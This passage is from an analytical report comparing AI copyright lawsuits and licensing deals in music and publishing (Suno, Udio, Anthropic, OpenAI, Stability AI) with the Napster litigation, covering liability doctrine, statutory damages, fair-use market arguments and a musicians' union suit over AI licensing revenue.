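The cases also differ in how often users received copyrighted material. In the Napster case, copyright holders owned or administered 87 per cent of the sampled downloads. OpenAI reports that its expert found text from the plaintiffs' books in 0.00007 per cent of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about 14 of them. The plaintiffs' expert found a similar share. He then made more than 5.3 million attempts to extract passages, and about one in 190 succeeded. The longest passage ran to 1,899 words, or 0.6 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*. These figures cover only the books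 in the lawsuit, so they do not measure how often ChatGPT reproduces protected writing in general, but they make it hard to portray the service as a substitute for buying those books.

The Supreme Court has also made it harder to hold a company responsible for its users' infringement. In 2019 a jury ordered the internet provider Cox to pay record companies and music publishers $1 billion because it kept serving customers it knew were sharing songs. An appeals court later threw out the finding of vicarious infringement and the damages, but upheld the finding of contributory infringement. In March 2026 the justices reversed the contributory finding too, because Cox had neither encouraged infringement nor tailored its service to it.

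Beezer relied on Napster's knowledge of specific infringing files, but after *Cox* that knowledge would no longer be enough for contributory infringement. Napster might well lose anyway, since its founders' messages and the small share of lawful use could support a finding that they had built the service for piracy. Before *Cox*, Stein let a contributory claim proceed against OpenAI and Microsoft, and Judge Eumi Lee in California let one proceed against Anthropic. Such claims now need evidence of intent.

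Artists suing Stability AI may have evidence of inducement. In 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed them to pursue that claim, partly because the company's chief executive had said that Stability compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. His statement resembles the evidence against Grokster, and the Supreme Court has left inducement intact as a basis for liability.

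They also left vicarious infringement alone, and that half of the Napster ruling still stands. The Class Plaintiffs rely on it against Microsoft, which they say profited from OpenAI's copying and could have controlled it. They quote Beezer's rule that a company with the power to block infringers must use that power to the fullest. In this argument, however, the infringer is OpenAI rather than the public.

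The Concord case shows how much harder it has become to stop a service before trial. The publishers sued in October 2023 because Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reproduced song lyrics. Anthropic agreed to keep filters against this, but in March 2025 Lee refused to bar it from training on the lyrics, because the publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair. In 2000 Patel could presume such harm once infringement looked likely, but appeals judges dropped that presumption after a 2006 Supreme Court decision on patents. In January 2026 the publishers sued again, accusing Anthropic of pirating more than 20,000 songs and seeking about $3 billion.

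In Britain, Getty dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion because it could not show that the training took place there. It argued instead that the finished model was itself an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025 because the model stores no images, though Getty won a narrow trademark claim over generated pictures that bore its watermark. She later let Getty appeal on the copyright question. Also in November 2025, a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's models, ruling that they had memorised German song lyrics and so contained reproductions of them.

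### The case against Suno

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno in Massachusetts, while Warner has settled. Suno has admitted training on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. The labels allege that Suno ripped many of them from YouTube by evading the site's technical protection against downloading. That would be a separate offence under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and fair use of the songs might not excuse it. Mills notes that Canadian news publishers made a similar claim against Anthropic in October 2026.

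The labels' case against Suno depends mainly on how the company acquired and copied its training data, and less on the songs it produces, because US law lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording if they do not reuse the recording itself. Suno has also pleaded copyright misuse, the defence that Judge Patel was still considering when Napster went bankrupt. Summary judgment motions are not due until June 2027.

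The labels first listed 560 recordings and later added 60,202 more. With one award for each recording, the possible statutory damages are:

| Recordings | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each, if wilful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 560 | $420,000 | $16.8 million | $84 million |
| Further 60,202 | $45.2 million | $1.81 billion | $9.03 billion |
| All 60,762 | $45.6 million | $1.82 billion | $9.11 billion |

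At the $3,100 a title that Anthropic paid for books, Suno would owe about $188 million for the full list.

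## Whether AI licensing repeats the path to iTunes and Spotify

The fight over file sharing ended with record companies licensing services that did much the same thing legally. Several writers expect the fight over AI to end the same way. Since October 2025, music companies and AI developers have signed enough licences for a first test of that forecast.

### The forecast and its critics

*Generative AI's Napster Moment* (Lyons, 2024) suggests that lawsuits over journalism might well end with developers paying for the material they train on, much as streaming replaced illegal file sharing. It adds that licence fees could keep new firms out of the market, and that existing AI tools will probably get worse before they get better.

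Vázquez (2025), in *Could AI music be the industry's next Napster moment?*, draws the same parallel. She worked as a lawyer for Virgin Music in the 1990s and thinks the industry recovered once it adapted to the new technology. But she sees a practical obstacle that Apple and Spotify did not face, which is that developers have trained on so many works, with so little record of their sources, that it is almost impossible to credit the creators or negotiate with each of them. The songs copied on Napster were easy to identify. She suggests that collecting societies could bargain for their members, or that legislators could create a statutory licence, which would let any developer use protected works for a standard fee. Copyright owners oppose a statutory licence, which would take away their power to refuse. Beezer protected that power when he rejected Napster's request for a compulsory royalty.

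Lopatto (2025) thought in *Can the music industry make AI the next Napster?* that record companies had an unusually strong position, because a handful of them control the industry, the case law favours them and they already have a system for licensing music. She reported that training licences cost between $1 and $4 a track. At that rate, licensing the 60,762 recordings in the labels' two suits against Suno would have cost at most about $243,000, though the labels would surely have asked far more for hits. If the labels win on every recording, the minimum statutory damages would be $45.6 million.

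Napster still exists as a brand, and its current chief executive also accepts the parallel. Acunto (2026) wrote that the original service failed because its business model did not exist yet. That explanation leaves out the labels, which contributed to the failure by refusing to license the paid service Napster proposed in 2001.

Other writers doubt that AI music resembles Napster. Werde's *AI, Streaming, and Why Fake Drake is not a Napster Moment* responds to "Heart on My Sleeve", an April 2023 song in which an anonymous producer used AI to imitate the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. Werde argued that Napster was free and better than what the shops sold, since it offered single songs and rare recordings on demand. The labels could not earn money from Napster, but they were already leaving many AI imitations online and collecting the royalties. He compared AI music instead to *The Grey Album*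 of 2004, an unauthorised mix of Jay-Z and the Beatles by the then unknown producer Danger Mouse. The labels could sue over such remixes but not really stop them, and remixing later became profitable.

Werde wrote before Suno and Udio were well known, and a year later the labels accused both of mass infringement. So far, he has been right that AI would not immediately wreck the music business. US recorded-music revenue grew slightly in 2025, whereas it fell by almost a fifth in the four years after Napster's launch.

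In *Is Generative Music Really the Next Napster?*, Powell (2024) asked who actually wanted songs made entirely by AI. Napster had about 80 million users at its height because nobody else offered a large catalogue to download. She expected AI music to succeed on that scale only if it let fans rework songs by artists they already liked.

Demand has since grown, though mostly among people who make the songs. Suno has more than 2 million paying subscribers, but Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes research by the data firm Luminate in which interest in AI music declined between May and November. The article also reports no lasting rise in listening to match the rise in uploads.

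### What the licences changed

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. According to Complete Music Update, they planned a new platform on which users could "customise, stream and share music" in a "licensed and protected environment". Artists would have to opt in before users could alter their music. Udio immediately stopped users from downloading the songs they had made, so they could no longer put new ones on Spotify. WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026) reports that many frustrated users left. Warner signed with Udio that November, and Merlin, the agency for independent labels, followed in January 2026, but Sony did not settle.

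Warner also settled with Suno in November 2025. Suno agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one on fully licensed material, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*. Suno released the new model, v6, in September 2026. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company had trained it from scratch on licensed data from partners, data from users and what the company had learned along the way. Boisvert (2026), in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*, notes that neither company disclosed how many songs Warner supplied or whether artists could exclude their songs. Artists must opt in, however, before Suno's users can work directly with their recordings.

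Universal and Warner also agreed with Stability AI in late 2025 to develop tools for professional musicians. All three major labels licensed Klay, a start-up building a music platform that it promised to train only on licensed music. In May 2026 Universal agreed to let Spotify's subscribers make AI covers and remixes of songs by participating artists, the first time Spotify had allowed users to create anything with AI. Claims Journal's *Spotify Strikes Deal With Universal Music* (2026) reports that Spotify's shares rose by around 16 per cent, although the companies disclosed neither the price nor the artists. Spotify will charge extra for the feature, and the artists will earn money from it on top of their normal royalties. The feature is close to the product that Powell predicted.

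Most of these products had not yet launched in September 2026. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that month that income from music creation would grow as Spotify, Udio, Klay and Stability AI launched theirs.

Text licensing began earlier. OpenAI licensed news stories from the Associated Press in July 2023 and signed deals with Vox Media, *Time* and *The Atlantic* in 2024. *The New York Times*, which had sued OpenAI, licensed its journalism to Amazon for AI training in May 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Amazon announced that it would retire a model in return.

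### Licences as evidence in court

Each new licence also gives copyright owners an argument in the remaining lawsuits. If some developers pay to train on music, a developer that takes it for free arguably deprives the owner of a fee, which would count as market harm under the fourth fair use factor. RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), which seven other music groups joined, makes this argument against Anthropic in the Concord case. It cites the deals with Udio, Stability AI and Klay as proof that a market for training licences already exists. In *On… Universal's pincer move, and Suno's legal loneliness*, Ingham had expected Universal to use the Udio deal this way, as "market validation" that AI companies need permission.

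Developers answer that the argument is circular. Whenever a judge excuses copying as fair use, the owner loses a fee it could otherwise have charged, so losing a fee cannot by itself show that the copying was unfair. Chhabria accepted this reasoning in *Kadrey v. Meta*, though he was receptive to the theory of market dilution. Meta had asked him to imagine an artist who copies books to make confetti. The authors might like to charge for that, but copyright protects their expression and does not cover every possible use of a book.

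The RIAA replied that confetti doesn't compete with books. It also cited a 1994 appeal ruling against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied scientific journal articles. The judges counted the lost fees against Texaco because publishers were already selling photocopying licences, although that market was fairly new. To avoid circularity, judges in later cases considered only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The US Copyright Office took a similar view of AI in May 2025, concluding that unlicensed training weighs against fair use where licences are available.

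James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Lopatto that a ruling either way would be circular. If judges recognise the licensing market, developers have to buy licences and the market grows, but if they do not, developers have little reason to buy and the market may shrink.

Some of the deals are weaker evidence of a real market than they look. Udio and Suno signed while facing statutory damages that could have bankrupted them, so they were paying to settle lawsuits as well as to license data. They also got rights that a win on fair use would not have given them, such as permission to let fans remix an artist's recordings. Brody told *Rolling Stone* that it was wrong to see the Warner partnership as "a desire to license the data for our models". That position is convenient for Suno, which is still pleading fair use against Universal and Sony, but it fits the products the company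 is building. The deals with Klay and Stability AI are better evidence, because the labels had not sued either company.

In the 2001 Napster ruling, Judge Robert Beezer did not have to decide whether a new kind of use deserved a fee, because Napster's users were downloading the same recordings that the labels wanted to sell.

### New songs instead of free copies

Most AI songs compete with existing recordings instead of copying them. The share of AI songs in Deezer's daily uploads rose from about 10 per cent in January 2025 to a peak of more than half in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026).

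Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts AI songs at only 1 to 3 per cent of all plays. In 2025, up to 85 per cent of plays of AI songs were fraudulent, generated to collect royalties, and Deezer refused to pay for them. If fraud continued at that rate, genuine plays of AI songs made up less than half of one per cent of all plays. Deezer excludes these songs from its recommendations, so their share may be higher on services that recommend them. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits if they worry about the problem.

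The damage is probably greatest where listeners don't care who is playing. Lopatto expected AI to be a much bigger threat to people who make background music for videos, adverts and telephone queues than to Taylor Swift. David Hughes, a former chief technology officer of the RIAA, told her that AI had already flooded the market for meditation music and that there was "no business making it anymore".

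This weakens the comparison with iTunes and Spotify, which drew people away from pirated copies by offering the same songs more conveniently. Licensing an AI generator does not draw people away from AI songs and may even increase the number of these songs, unless the licence keeps them on the generator's own site, as Udio's does.

### What remains after the copying stops

Napster had little to offer once its users could no longer exchange files. A trained model, by contrast, keeps working even if its developer deletes every recording used to train it, so an order against further copying would leave the developer with a valuable product. Suno's promise to retire its original model therefore matters more than a promise to stop downloading songs would have.

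Even retiring a model may not remove everything it learned from unlicensed music. Suno's users had made millions of songs with the older models. If the user data used to train v6 included those songs, v6 could have indirectly learned some of what the older models learned from unlicensed recordings. Universal and Sony allege something similar in their second suit, accusing Suno of finding a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026). PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno has asked the court to pause that suit until the judge rules on fair use in the first one.

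### Richer defendants

Legal risk helped keep large investors away from file-sharing services, but it has not kept them away from AI. Suno raised $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion while Universal and Sony were suing it, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, so its $1.5 billion settlement with authors was about 0.4 per cent of its value. By contrast, Napster offered the record companies $1 billion, more than twelve times Patel's highest estimate of the company's value.

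The RIAA argues that Anthropic can easily afford licences and that having to buy them would not threaten AI. But a company that can afford licences can also afford years of litigation, and so far the poorer defendant has given up more. WBUR points out that Udio has about 25 employees and has raised less money than Suno, which weakened its position in negotiations. Udio gave up downloads, the feature its users seem to have valued most. This partly supports Lyons's worry about small firms, since a start-up without backers like Suno's or Anthropic's would have even less room to bargain.

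Suno's wealth does not make it safe, since the maximum statutory damages on the labels' full list of recordings are well above its valuation.

### Quicker licences

Universal licensed Udio sixteen months after the labels sued it, and Warner licensed Suno a month later. Apple opened its iTunes store more than three years after the labels sued Napster.

The difference was smaller than the dates make it look. Napster signed with MusicNet eighteen months after the suit, and the labels' own subscription services opened six months later. Those services gave customers less than free file sharing did. Udio's licensed platform could have the same problem, since people can still make songs with other generators and keep them.

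The labels start from a better position this time. They already license tens of millions of recordings to streaming services, which have the systems to count plays and pay for them. Warner's deal with Suno has also produced something people can buy. But v6 had been out for only three months by December 2026, too short to tell whether licensed AI music will earn much.

### Who gets paid

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, resigned as a vice-president of Stability AI when the company decided that training on copyrighted work was fair use. In *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere*, he argues that the deal protects even artists who never use AI, because Udio's songs can no longer compete with theirs on Spotify. He also welcomes the promise that artists will choose whether to take part and be paid both when Udio trains on their music and when a user reworks it.

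The published terms support his point about competition better than his point about consent. Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, had told staff that the company would ask artists before letting an AI system imitate their voices, and songwriters before letting one build on their songs. But Complete Music Update reported that the major labels had resisted calls to seek explicit consent for general training, and it found very little information on how labels and artists would divide the money. The artist manager Irving Azoff raised the same concerns the day after the deal. Kyncl has since said that Warner's artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno's subscribers, but not how much they will get.

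His promise does not clearly cover the session musicians who play on other people's records. In June 2026 their union, the American Federation of Musicians, sued Universal and Warner over their Udio deals, and Warner over its Suno deal. The union says the labels "received significant compensation" and shared none of it with its 70,000 members, according to Miami Herald's *Musicians shortchanged by AI deals with labels, lawsuit alleges*. It also says the labels refuse to tell it which recordings they licensed.

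The suit depends on a clause in the union's contract with the labels that requires notice and negotiated payment when a label puts a recording to a "new use". The union says training an AI model is such a use. According to Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*, Warner answered that no contract entitles the union's members to any AI licensing revenue and that they were trying to use a judge to gain leverage in negotiations. The labels also point out that the clause sets no rate for AI, so the payment has to be negotiated. That is a reasonable objection to a judge setting the amount, but it does not explain why the labels should be excused from giving the union notice.

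The labels and the musicians' union have both complained that AI songs leave less of the streaming royalty pool for everyone else. In 2024 the labels accused Suno and Udio of flooding the market with songs that "substantially dilute the royalty pools paid out to artists". The American Federation of Musicians quotes those words in its complaint, and its lawyers argue that labels which sued in the name of human creators cannot now withhold the proceeds from those creators. There is still little evidence of this dilution. Deezer says that AI songs have had a minimal effect on the royalties it pays, because it does not recommend them or pay for fraudulent plays.

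In mid-September 2026, Judge Edgardo Ramos was still considering whether to dismiss the union's suit. If he lets it proceed, Universal and Warner may have to disclose their AI contracts and the recordings they supplied, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026).
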